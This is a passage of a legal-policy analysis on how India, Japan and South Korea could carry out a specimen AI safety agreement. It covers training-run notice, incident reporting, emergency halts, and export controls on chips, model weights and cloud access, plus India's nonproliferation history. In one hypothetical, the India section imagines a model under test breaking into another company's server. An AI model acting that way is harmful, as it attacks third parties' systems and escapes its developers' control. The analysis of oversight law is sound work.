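The ordinance could also let officials halt a dangerous run first and hear the developer afterwards. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted a later hearing in the case of Maneka Gandhi, a journalist whose passport the government had impounded. The developer could still ask a High Court to suspend the order. An Indian company could argue that the halt unreasonably restricted its freedom to do business. A foreign company could not rely on that freedom, which belongs only to citizens, but it could argue that the order was arbitrary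 or deprived it of property without lawful authority.

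## India: regulating developers under the Information Technology Act and a future AI law

India has no general AI statute. If it joined an AI agreement before Parliament passed such a statute, and the President issued no ordinance, the government would have to rely mainly on *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). Parliament passed that act to give legal recognition to electronic commerce and to electronic filing with government agencies. It added most of the powers that matter for AI through the *IT Amendment Act 2008* (2008).

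Most of these powers concern platforms that carry other people's content. The main exception is section 70B, which lets the national cyber response team give directions to anyone, including a company that only trains models.

### Which powers reach a developer

| Section | Whom it covers | What the government can do | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69A | Intermediaries | Order them to block public access to online information | Up to seven years in prison and a fine |
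| 70B | Service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and anyone else | Demand information and give directions on cybersecurity | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000), or both |
| 79 | Intermediaries | Set conditions for their legal immunity | Loss of the immunity |
| 87 | Depends on the section that a rule carries out | Make delegated rules | If no other penalty applies, up to 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000) plus compensation |

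An intermediary is a person or company that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for someone else, or provides a service connected with those records. Telephone companies, web hosts and search engines are examples. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, an immunity often called safe harbour. To keep it, an intermediary must observe due diligence, follow the government's guidelines, and remove unlawful material after official notice. It must also either only provide access to a communication system, or not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents.

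Mondaq's *AI governance guidelines* points out that a chatbot fits those conditions badly because it composes its own answers. In *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects*, the law firm DSK Legal thinks a platform may keep its immunity if it merely hosts an AI tool that another company develops and runs. A platform that runs its own model has a weaker claim. On 2 January 2026, the IT ministry sent X a notice about explicit images made with the platform's own chatbot, Grok. The ministry accused X of failing in its due diligence, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* (2026).

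In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that this depends on the service and its functions, as reported in Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* (2026). The answer leaves developers unsure whether they have immunity. It also leaves the government unsure of its powers, because a company that is not an intermediary has no immunity to lose and so can ignore the conditions attached to it.

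Section 69A lets the government block access on grounds such as national security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. India used it in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. Officials could use it to cut Indian users off from a dangerous chatbot, and in an emergency they could do so before giving the company a hearing. But the power covers only public access, so it does not apply to a model still in training.

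Section 70B is wider, allowing the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) to direct "service providers, intermediaries, data centres, body corporate and any other person". Parliament raised the maximum fine for non-compliance a hundredfold in 2023 (MeitY, *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment*, 2023). Executives also face a prison term, because the Act generally treats those in charge of a company as guilty of its offences.

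On 28 April 2022 CERT-In used this power to require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Its list of 20 kinds of incident includes attacks on AI systems. The directions took effect for most companies two months later, and CERT-In said they also covered foreign companies serving users in India. The directions required providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to record their customers' details. ExpressVPN removed its servers from India instead. A developer that objected to a direction about training could likewise rent computers in another country.

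Section 87 allows the government to make rules to carry out the Act and lists subjects they may cover. The list includes guidelines for intermediaries under section 79, which the government cited as the basis for *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011). Training AI models is not on the list. The government must lay its rules before both houses of Parliament, which can change or annul them, but the rules can take effect before the houses consider them.

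### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

The government can bind platforms within months using section 87. In its most recent major use of the section, the ministry published draft amendments on AI-generated content on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 13 November. It notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they came into force on 20 February, about four months after the draft.

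The amendments cover audio and visual material that AI has created or altered to look real. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements, and educational or design work done in good faith. Intermediaries must use technical measures to stop people from making or spreading unlawful synthetic content. They must also attach traceable metadata to lawful synthetic content and warn users about the penalties for misuse. These duties can apply to a developer that offers an image or video generator if the developer counts as an intermediary.

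Platforms must also take down unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or competent authority, down from 36. The October draft did not include this change, so platforms had only ten days' notice. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), the government has since proposed that labels on synthetic video stay visible throughout.

A company that breaks the rules loses its immunity for content posted by others and may face prosecution under other laws. This is a serious threat to a social network with hundreds of millions of posts, but it matters little to a developer training a model, because the developer is not carrying anyone else's content at that stage.

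### The 2024 advisory and the fact-checking rule

The ministry had already tried to control the release of AI models in March 2024. Google's chatbot Gemini had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Modi is a fascist, and the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaking the IT Rules. Days later, on 1 March, the ministry told platforms to get its permission before releasing AI tools that were "under-testing" or "unreliable", and demanded immediate compliance, according to Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*.

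Industry objected strongly, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but asked companies to label unreliable models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the government's uneven approach to differing views among officials, and notes that the IT ministry itself favours light regulation.

The ministry gave no legal reason for its retreat, and no court ruled on the advisory. But the advisory's legal basis was very weak, because an advisory is not a rule under section 87, and neither the Act nor the IT Rules require a licence to release software. Chandrasekhar described permission as a kind of insurance for platforms against lawsuits from users, which is hard to reconcile with a binding requirement.

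The same demand might have failed even as a formal rule. On 6 April 2023 (written answer to the Rajya Sabha, 2024), the government amended the IT Rules so that an official unit could label online statements about the government's business "fake, false or misleading". Platforms that kept such statements online risked losing their immunity. The political satirist Kunal Kamra and several media groups challenged the amendment. Two Bombay High Court judges disagreed with each other on the case in January 2024, and a third decided it against the government in September.

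The third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, found that the amendment violated the constitutional rights to equality, to free speech and to do business. He held that the words "fake, false or misleading" were too vague, and that the Constitution does not allow the state to restrict speech merely because it is untrue. He also held that the amendment exceeded the powers Parliament had given the government in the IT Act.

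The last reason would matter most for a rule on training. Free speech would probably play a smaller part, and a threshold of 10^26 operations is much clearer than "misleading". But section 79 concerns liability for other people's content, and a rule made under it would have to serve that purpose. The government could instead rely on its general power to make rules that carry out the Act, but the Supreme Court held in 2000, in a case about tea estates in Himachal Pradesh, that rules made under such a power cannot create obligations that the parent statute does not contemplate.

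In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court read section 79 broadly, rejecting X's challenge to a government portal through which officials send takedown notices under that section. X had argued that officials should have used section 69A, which has stronger safeguards. The ruling helps the government regulate content on platforms, but does not give officials power over model development.

The ministry still uses immunity to influence products before their release. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, the ministry gave the company three days to explain why it should not face action under section 79. It also asked WhatsApp to hold back the feature in India during a consultation, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In her next column, Nadkarni reported that the episode had led people to ask whether safe harbour was becoming a form of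 advance approval. The tactic can work against a messaging service because the service depends on immunity from liability for its users' messages.

### Duties 1, 2 and 5 under the present Act

Suppose the Hyderabad developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations uses its own chips and has not yet released a product.

The Act does not require the developer to give notice, so duty 1 has no direct basis. CERT-In could try to direct data centres to report every training run above the threshold. It would argue that section 70B gives it the function of forecasting cyber incidents, and that a highly capable model may be used for cyberattacks. The developer could answer that training a model is not a cyber incident, and that the same reasoning would let CERT-In demand notice of almost any powerful software project. The developer's argument is probably stronger.

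Section 69 allows the government to order access to information on a computer for reasons such as national security, and anyone in charge of the computer who refuses to help faces up to seven years in prison. Officials could use this power to check the size of a training run, but only if they already knew about the run.

India comes closer to meeting duty 2, and for some incidents its rule is stricter than the specimen agreement. If thieves broke into the developer's network and copied its model weights, the company would have to report it within six hours, instead of the agreement's 72. The same would probably apply if a model under test broke into another company's server. But if a user got instructions for making a toxin from the model, the developer would not have to report it, because no computer was attacked. CERT-In could issue a new direction listing more AI incidents, perhaps within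 weeks, but only incidents related to cybersecurity. Parliament would have to extend the reporting duty to other incidents.

For duty 5, CERT-In's power to issue directions is again the closest fit, because its functions include "emergency measures for handling cyber security incidents". If the half-trained model was attacking outside computers, CERT-In could plausibly order the developer to stop the run. It could not order a stop on the grounds that the finished model might help people make biological weapons. The government can also declare a computer system that is critical to the country a protected system and set its security practices, but it can use those powers only to protect the system, not to shut down lawful work on it.

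A developer that defied a valid direction would risk a fine equal to the cost of about half an hour of training on the 100,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples. The possible prison term makes the direction a stronger deterrent than a corrective order under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which is backed only by a small fine. But a court can hear the case only after an authorised officer files a complaint, and the training run could finish long before the trial.

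### From the Digital India Act to an AI law

The government has been planning to replace the Act for several years. In March 2023 Chandrasekhar presented the idea of a Digital India Act, which would have regulated high-risk AI and reconsidered whether platforms should have immunity at all. That November, Business Standard still described the bill as upcoming. The government does not appear to have published a draft or introduced a bill in Parliament.

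The ministry then turned to guidelines, consulting on a report from 6 January to 27 February 2025 and releasing the final text that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on MeitY report on AI governance guidelines development*. In a preface to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, called the approach a "techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures". Such a framework relies partly on technical tools, such as watermarks, to achieve what a law would otherwise require.

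The committee behind the guidelines concluded that existing laws could deal with much of the risk from AI. However, it recommended amending the IT Act to settle how the law classifies AI companies, who is liable for harm and whether AI systems get safe harbour (Khaitan & Co, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, but they create no legal duty to report to it.

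The government changed its position in the summer of 2026. On 11 June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law because AI had changed the world since Parliament wrote the Act. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, said the time had probably come "to look at a separate legislation", but would not predict when it might pass. On 9 July he said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

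On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm, and would form the basis for future regulation (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). On 23 October he said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)), and he now expected the paper in the "coming weeks".

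On 6 December, four weeks after the consultation paper was due, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had still not published it. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, which suggests that it may be rethinking how to treat the most capable ones, though it could also simply be late.

Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* lists several ideas for the planned law: liability for companies that develop advanced models, safeguards for AI agents, and protected settings in which companies could test new products. It does not mention notice before training or a power to halt a training run.

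A bill from an individual member of Parliament, published in December 2025, goes further in some respects. It would require developers to keep records of their compliance with ethical standards and allow fines of up to 50 million rupees, or over half a million dollars. An ethics committee would investigate complaints, and a company could lose its licence to deploy an AI system, according to Bar and Bench. The bill has almost no chance of passing, since Parliament last passed a bill from an individual member in 1970.

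### Whether India needs a separate law

Vaishnaw used to oppose relying on a law. Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, he contrasted India with countries that believe "a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. He argued that officials need the technical ability to detect a deepfake or test a model, whatever the statute requires. In its annual economic survey, the government also recommended separate approaches for different sectors, given India's limited capital, energy and computing capacity (Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*).

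Sector regulators can act quickly. In early June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of the month to assess their exposure to cyberattacks that use frontier AI and get their boards to approve the results. The government can also act as a customer, and it may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). But these measures regulate the companies that use AI, and the Reserve Bank has no authority over a developer that is training a model and has no connection with a bank.

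A large new statute could also take years. An expert committee produced the first draft of India's data protection law in July 2018. Parliament passed an act in August 2023, and it will take full effect only in May 2027. If ministers wait for an AI law that also settles copyright, liability and deepfakes, a dispute over any of these could delay the rules on dangerous training runs.

The case for new legislation is nevertheless much stronger for implementing the specimen agreement than for regulating AI in general. Courts can often apply existing laws on fraud, privacy or defamation when someone misuses AI. But no existing law requires notice of a training run or gives officials a general power to stop one. Clearer rules would also benefit developers, because the ministry now relies on advisories and on notices that require an answer within days.

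Parliament could meet the agreement's requirements with a short amendment to the IT Act. The amendment could require developers to give notice of training runs above a compute threshold, extend incident reporting beyond cybersecurity, and let a named official halt a run, with penalties for refusal. This would fit the guidelines' approach of making targeted changes, and the government could introduce it without waiting for the full AI law.

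Even passing the full law might not be enough. When Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper, he said its most important subject was safety "related to AI use". A law on that subject could hold companies responsible for deepfakes and harmful chatbots but still let the Hyderabad developer train its model without telling anyone.

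## Using export control law in Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea could probably implement Duty 4 of the specimen agreement, on export licences, before any of the other duties, because both governments can add items to their control lists without a vote in parliament. Chips fit easily into the existing export laws, but model weights are harder to classify.

### Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

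The Act deals with goods and technology separately. Under Article 48, anyone exporting listed goods needs permission from the head of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Article 25 requires the same permission for listed technology, defined as technology "for designing, manufacturing, or using a specified type of goods" in the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act*, 1949).

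Article 25 covers technology that a resident of Japan provides to a non-resident, so it can apply even if the technology stays in the country. METI's circular on technology transfers extends this rule to technology provided to some residents with strong foreign ties, such as a person who receives at least a quarter of their annual income from a foreign government. A Tokyo laboratory could therefore need a licence to share listed technology with a researcher in its own office who has such ties.

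Japan's export control list is set out in delegated rules, according to METI's reference slides (2023). Cabinet orders name the categories, such as integrated circuits, and ministerial ordinances give the technical specifications that decide which products in a category need a licence. METI can therefore change a specification by itself, but a new category needs a Cabinet decision. On 11 November 2025 the Cabinet added three categories, including machines that make peptides, according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade Control Order* (2025). The additions took effect on 14 February 2026, 95 days later.

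METI also controls unlisted items if their intended use or end user raises concern. Exporters have long needed a licence for items that might help someone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The government strengthened the equivalent rules for conventional weapons in April 2025, and most of the changes took effect on 9 October 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters of certain items to most countries must now check both the intended use and the end user. For exports to a group of trusted countries, they need a licence only if METI notifies them of a concern (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). METI also publishes a list of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons work. The list is not an embargo, but exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation unless the item clearly will not be used for weapons.

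These rules might stop a developer from sending an unlisted model to a foreign weapons laboratory. But their tests concern weapons, so they would not cover a model that is dangerous because nobody can control it.

The penalties are much heavier than those in the AI laws. A person who exports most kinds of listed items without a licence faces up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 20 million yen. A company can be fined up to 700 million yen (about $4.4 million), the cost of 22 hours of training on the 100,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples. The maximum rises to five times the value of the goods if that is higher, so a company that illegally exported $50 million worth of chips could be fined $250 million. METI can also ban an offender from exporting for up to three years.

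In an urgent case, Article 51 lets the minister suspend shipments of particular goods, or shipments to particular destinations, for up to a month. This would give METI time to write a permanent rule for chips, but the power does not cover technology.

### The 2023 controls on chip-making equipment

Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chip-making equipment show how quickly the government can turn an international understanding into duties for companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, then asked Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Japan Times (2023). The governments did not announce it, as Swanson (2023) also reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access to Chip Tech*.

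| Date in 2023 | Step | Days since the understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | The three governments reportedly reach an understanding | 0 |
| 31 March | METI publishes a draft and invites comments | 63 |
| 29 April | The comment period ends | 92 |
| 23 May | METI promulgates the final ordinance | 116 |
| 23 July | The controls take effect | 177 |

The whole process took just under six months. The start date comes from press reports, but the 114 days from the published draft to entry into force are certain. The comment period lasted 30 days, according to dates given by Baker McKenzie. More than half of the 114 days came after promulgation, while companies prepared to comply, so METI could have moved faster in an emergency.

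METI's outline of the changes lists eleven kinds of machine for depositing thin films on silicon wafers, four for printing circuit patterns, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The controls also cover the technology needed to design or make these machines.

The rules apply to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out, and do not name China. However, exporters need an individual licence for each sale to China, while they can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

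The Diet was in session when METI published the draft and when it promulgated the final text, but it did not vote on either. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, issued the final text as Ministerial Ordinance No. 25. The Act requires the government to seek the Diet's approval within 20 days for some measures that the Cabinet orders to protect Japan's own peace and security, but not for ordinary licensing under Articles 25 and 48. The Ohira principles did not require a vote either, because the government never presented the understanding as a binding agreement. Nishimura said only that Japan had exchanged views with allied and like-minded countries, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by a Japanese centre that advises exporters.

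### South Korea's Foreign Trade Act and industrial technology law

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which include technology. The industry ministry lists them in a public notice, which it can change after consulting other ministries and inviting public comments. The Act also covers technology that a Korean passes to a foreigner within the country. Exporters need a separate "situational" licence for unlisted items that a buyer might divert to weapons.

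A person who exports strategic items without a licence faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the items' value. If the aim was to spread weapons internationally, the limits rise to seven years and five times the value.

The Act requires the ministry to base its list on the principles of the international export control regimes named in the enforcement decree. These include the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. An amendment that took effect in August 2024 also lets the ministry follow comparable forms of multilateral coordination. This makes it easier for South Korea to adopt controls agreed on by a smaller group of states, which matters because Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, can block changes to its lists.

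The controls on Russia show how quickly the notice can grow. In March 2022, South Korea began requiring situational licences for 57 unlisted items bound for Russia or Belarus. By early 2024 the requirement covered 1,159 items, including cars with engines larger than two litres. On 20 June 2024, a day after Russia and North Korea signed a defence treaty, the government announced another 243 items, for a total of 1,402. The additions took effect in early September without a vote in the National Assembly.

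A second statute, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, protects valuable know-how from foreign competitors. The government designates "national core technologies", such as methods of making advanced memory chips. A company needs approval to export one that it developed with state research funds. To export any other, it must notify the ministry, which can stop the export if it would seriously harm national security. Stealing a national core technology for use abroad carries a prison sentence of at least three years.

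This second statute could protect a Korean developer's training methods, and perhaps its weights, if the government designated them. But it is meant to protect the country's industrial advantage, so it would be a poor basis for controlling a model that had little commercial value and could help someone build a weapon.

### Chips and computers

Japan put advanced AI chips on its control list in 2025. METI issued the ordinance on 3 April, and it took effect on 28 May, 55 days later. METI's explanation of the changes sets two main tests for a chip:

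- **Processing performance.** METI multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The result must be at least 6,000.
- **Data transfer.** The chip must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory chips.

An Nvidia H100 meets both tests. It performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 16,000, and it can exchange 900 gigabytes a second. The older A100 scores about 5,000, which is below the threshold. Any computer containing a listed chip also needs a licence, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by shipping complete servers.

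The second test misses powerful chips that transfer data more slowly. After the United States adopted a similar test in 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which kept most of the H100's processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The United States dropped its transfer test in 2023. METI could drop its own by ordinance if the parties to an AI agreement adopted a stricter definition of an advanced chip.

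South Korea does not appear to have an equivalent entry for AI chips. Its list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's entry for computers, which Japan's list also contains. That entry measures performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which is used mostly in scientific work. A server with eight H100s easily exceeds the limit of 70 trillion weighted operations a second, but servers with some newer AI chips might not, because those chips have much lower 64-bit performance. South Korea's industry ministry could copy Japan's AI chip entry into its notice.

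American law already fills part of this gap. Most advanced AI chips in both countries are American designs, and the United States claims the power to license their re-export. In December 2024 it also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea with American technology. However, these controls serve American policy, and the United States can relax them without Japan's or South Korea's agreement.

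### Model weights

Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to list model weights. In Japan, METI would first have to decide whether weights count as technology. Its circular defines a program as a series of commands that an electronic device can carry out. Weights are numbers, but a model cannot run without them. The circular's note on licence applications treats the data normally needed to run a program as part of it, which supports including weights.

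A bigger problem is that Article 25 links technology to goods, and a general-purpose model is not tied to any product. Chip design software, by contrast, is plainly technology for making a particular product, and METI listed several kinds in 2025. METI could argue that a model able to help design biological weapons is technology for making them, but a developer could reply that the same is true of a good microbiology textbook.

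If Japan ratified the specimen agreement, the government could also use Article 25(6), which lets it require permission for services that residents supply to non-residents if unrestricted supply would prevent Japan from carrying out a treaty. Supplying weights to a foreign customer arguably counts as such a service. The penalty is lower, at up to three years in prison and a fine of 1 million yen or three times the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The rule might also not cover a developer that moved weights to its own foreign branch, since a company does not supply a service to itself. It would be safer for the Diet to add weights to Article 25 by name.

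South Korea could probably list model weights without a new statute. Its Foreign Trade Act covers goods, software and other electronic information, so the ministry would not need to connect a model to a particular product. The government could name the specimen agreement as an international control regime in the enforcement decree, and the ministry could then add weights to its notice.

Japan and South Korea could use a definition from an American rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the weights were already public. The United States announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply.

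### Published models

Japan and South Korea both exempt published technology from export controls. Japan's METI circular also exempts a transaction whose purpose is to publish the technology. So even if Japan added model weights to its control list, a developer that could not get a licence to send its model to one foreign customer could lawfully post it online for everyone.

The specimen agreement has no exception for published models, so both states would have to narrow this exemption or negotiate an exception. Japan's exemption is in a ministerial ordinance and South Korea's is in the enforcement decree, so neither change would need a vote in parliament. Narrowing the exemption would still be controversial, because it protects academic publication and open-source software. South Korea's programme to develop domestic models, which began in 2025, encouraged companies to release them openly.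 A sensible compromise might be to require a licence only for the first publication of weights above a set threshold, since a licence achieves little once anyone can download a copy.

### Cloud access

Whether remote use counts as an export depends on what the foreign customer uses. Japan's METI has had rules on cloud services since 2013, and these would apply to a model if it were on the control list.

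| What a company in Japan does | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Sends a listed model to a customer in Singapore | Yes |
| Stores its own copy on a rented server in Singapore | Normally no, unless it knows the server's owner can read or use the copy |
| Lets the customer use the listed model online without downloading it | Yes, unless an exemption for commercially available software applies |
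| Rents listed chips in a Tokyo data centre to the customer | The circular does not address this |

The third rule is strict because METI treats making a program available for use as providing it. A developer would need the licence before opening the service to foreign customers. The exemption for software on general sale might cover an ordinary chatbot subscription, so METI would have to exclude the most capable models from the exemption.

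The largest gap in Japan's export controls is rented chips. A foreign company that cannot buy 10,000 H100s can rent them in Tokyo and download the trained model afterwards. Article 48 does not apply because no goods leave Japan. The specimen agreement also covers only exports of chips, so Japan could meet duty 4 while still allowing these rentals. If the parties extended the duty to rented computing power, METI could probably use Article 25(6) again, since renting out chips is plainly a service.

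South Korea's position is less certain. Its rules cover technology sent by email or other electronic means, or taught in person. A foreign customer who only queries a model in Seoul receives answers but not the weights, so a court would probably not call this a transfer. Renting out a chip in Seoul does not export it either. The government would need to amend the decree, and perhaps the Act, to license either activity.

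### Training at home

Export control law cannot stop a domestic training run. Suppose a developer in Tokyo uses chips already in Japan for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps the finished model for its Japanese staff. The developer has exported nothing and supplied nothing to a foreigner, so METI has no licence application to refuse. The same would be true of Naver in Seoul, and any duty on Naver to give notice of a run or stop it would have to come from the AI Basic Act.

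Japan could try to regulate large training runs indirectly through import controls. Article 52 lets the government require approval for imports in order to carry out a treaty, and Article 67 lets ministers attach conditions. METI could approve a shipment of AI chips on condition that the buyer gives notice of any large training run. But a condition may go no further than is necessary for the approval, and the ordinary fine for breaking one is only 100,000 yen (about $630). The threat of a ban on further imports might be more effective. Even so, the condition would not apply to chips already in the country.

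Licensing also depends on exporters who know they are exporting and are willing to apply. A hacker who steals weights will not apply, and officials cannot retrieve a copy once it is abroad. Duty 4 would work only if developers also protected their models well, which the specimen agreement does not require.

### The case against relying on export controls

The speed of export controls reduces parliamentary scrutiny. In 2023 members of the Diet could not compare METI's ordinance with what Japan had promised, because the governments had not published their understanding. Companies also have less protection than usual, because the Act exempts these licences from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on applications and adverse decisions. A company can request a review with a public hearing, but it may have lost the sale by then.

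States can also easily use such powers against each other in disputes, as Japan and South Korea know from experience. On 1 July 2019 METI announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need individual licences to send three chip-making materials to South Korea. Japan then removed South Korea from its list of trusted countries, and South Korea removed Japan from its own list and complained to the WTO. Japan said it was worried about weak South Korean controls, but many South Koreans saw the move as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. The two governments restored each other's status only in 2023. A safety agreement would be weaker if its members suspected that licence refusals were really about trade or history.

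Defenders of these controls can answer that parliament chose to delegate the details and can take the power back. Technical specifications change too often for legislators to vote on each one. Export controls are also already used to implement shared safety rules. To comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, METI refuses all licences to provide technology for certain chemicals to countries outside specified groups.

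The reply is convincing for the specimen agreement, but less so for the 2023 controls. The Diet and the National Assembly would have to approve the agreement, so they would know what their governments had promised before any ministry changed its list. All the parties would also have the same duty to license exports, which would make it harder to present a measure against one rival as a safety rule. But each government would decide individual applications, and the agreement sets no criteria for refusing them. The parties could reduce the risk of abuse by agreeing on such criteria and requiring each ministry to report its decisions to parliament.

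## India's record with nonproliferation treaties and export controls

India's government could ratify an AI agreement without a vote in Parliament, but it might not want to. India has never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the treaty banning nuclear tests. It has nevertheless accepted many similar duties through its own laws, a special arrangement with nuclear suppliers and membership of three export control groups.

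### Why India refused the nuclear treaties

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They must negotiate towards disarmament but have no deadline for it. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify their nuclear material.

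India supported a 1965 United Nations resolution that called for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and other powers, and it thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to provide one. It also had a security reason to refuse, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by disarming.

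In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely, which in India's view made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, titled his 1998 essay on the subject "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In 2007 Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee called the NPT a "flawed treaty".

India had called for an end to nuclear tests as early as 1954, but it opposed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It had three main objections:

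- **No timetable for disarmament.** On 30 August 1996 India's ambassador, Prakash Shah, said India would negotiate a test ban linked to the elimination of nuclear weapons within a set time, according to the United Nations (1996).
- **A narrow ban.** The treaty banned explosions but allowed laboratory tests and computer simulations, which favoured states with advanced programmes. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, called it only a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty", as quoted in Outlook's *The scope of CTBT*.
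- **Pressure to join.** The treaty could enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Ghose said this denied India its "right of voluntary consent", according to a press release of 20 August from the United Nations (1996).

The negotiating conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so India could stop it from forwarding the text. Other states took the treaty directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. India's refusal had wide support at home. The foreign minister told the lower house that an earlier debate there had represented "a national consensus" (Gujral 1996, *Statement re*).

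In June 1996 India objected to the test ban treaty on grounds of national security as well as fairness. It had prepared a nuclear test in late 1995 but dropped the plan under American pressure. In May 1998 it carried out tests that the treaty would have banned.

The test-ban treaty is still not in force, partly because India, the United States and China have not ratified it. The dispute over the 44 states suggests that an AI agreement should not name India as a state that must ratify before the agreement enters into force. Such a clause would let India block the agreement and would also give it cause for complaint.

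### Obligations India accepted by another route

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2004 | The UN Security Council adopts Resolution 1540 |
| June 2005 | India's statute on weapons of mass destruction becomes law |
| July 2005 | India and the United States announce plans for civil nuclear cooperation |
| March 2006 | India publishes a plan to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities |
| August 2008 | The IAEA's board approves a safeguards agreement with India |
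| September 2008 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts India from its main export restriction |
| May 2009 | The safeguards agreement takes effect |
| July 2014 | An additional protocol takes effect |
| June 2016 | India joins the Missile Technology Control Regime |
| December 2017 | India joins the Wassenaar Arrangement |
| January 2018 | India joins the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items |

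Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. India had objected to the Security Council making law for all states, but within 14 months it passed a statute known as the WMD Act of 2005. The most serious offences under the Act carry five years to life in prison.

The preamble to India's 2005 Weapons of Mass Destruction Act calls India a nuclear weapon state and repeats, almost word for word, the NPT's ban on helping other countries to acquire such weapons. India therefore accepted in its own law the main duty that the NPT places on nuclear-weapon states, while claiming a status that the treaty denies it.

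India went further in its agreement with the United States, promising to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA verify that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. It finished doing so in 2014. India kept the other eight reactors and its fast breeder programme outside safeguards, and it alone decides whether future reactors are civilian. It also accepted a limited version of the IAEA's additional protocol, which normally widens the agency's access.

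In return, India gained access to foreign uranium and reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states had formed in response to India's 1974 test, normally bars nuclear sales to countries without safeguards on all their facilities. All 45 members had to agree to exempt India. The Indian government refused to make its testing moratorium a treaty obligation, but it publicly reaffirmed the moratorium the day before the group decided.

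Parliament did not vote on the safeguards agreement, but the communist parties withdrew their support for the government over the American deal. The government then survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by only 275 to 256. An AI agreement that looked like a concession to Washington could cause similar trouble for a coalition government.

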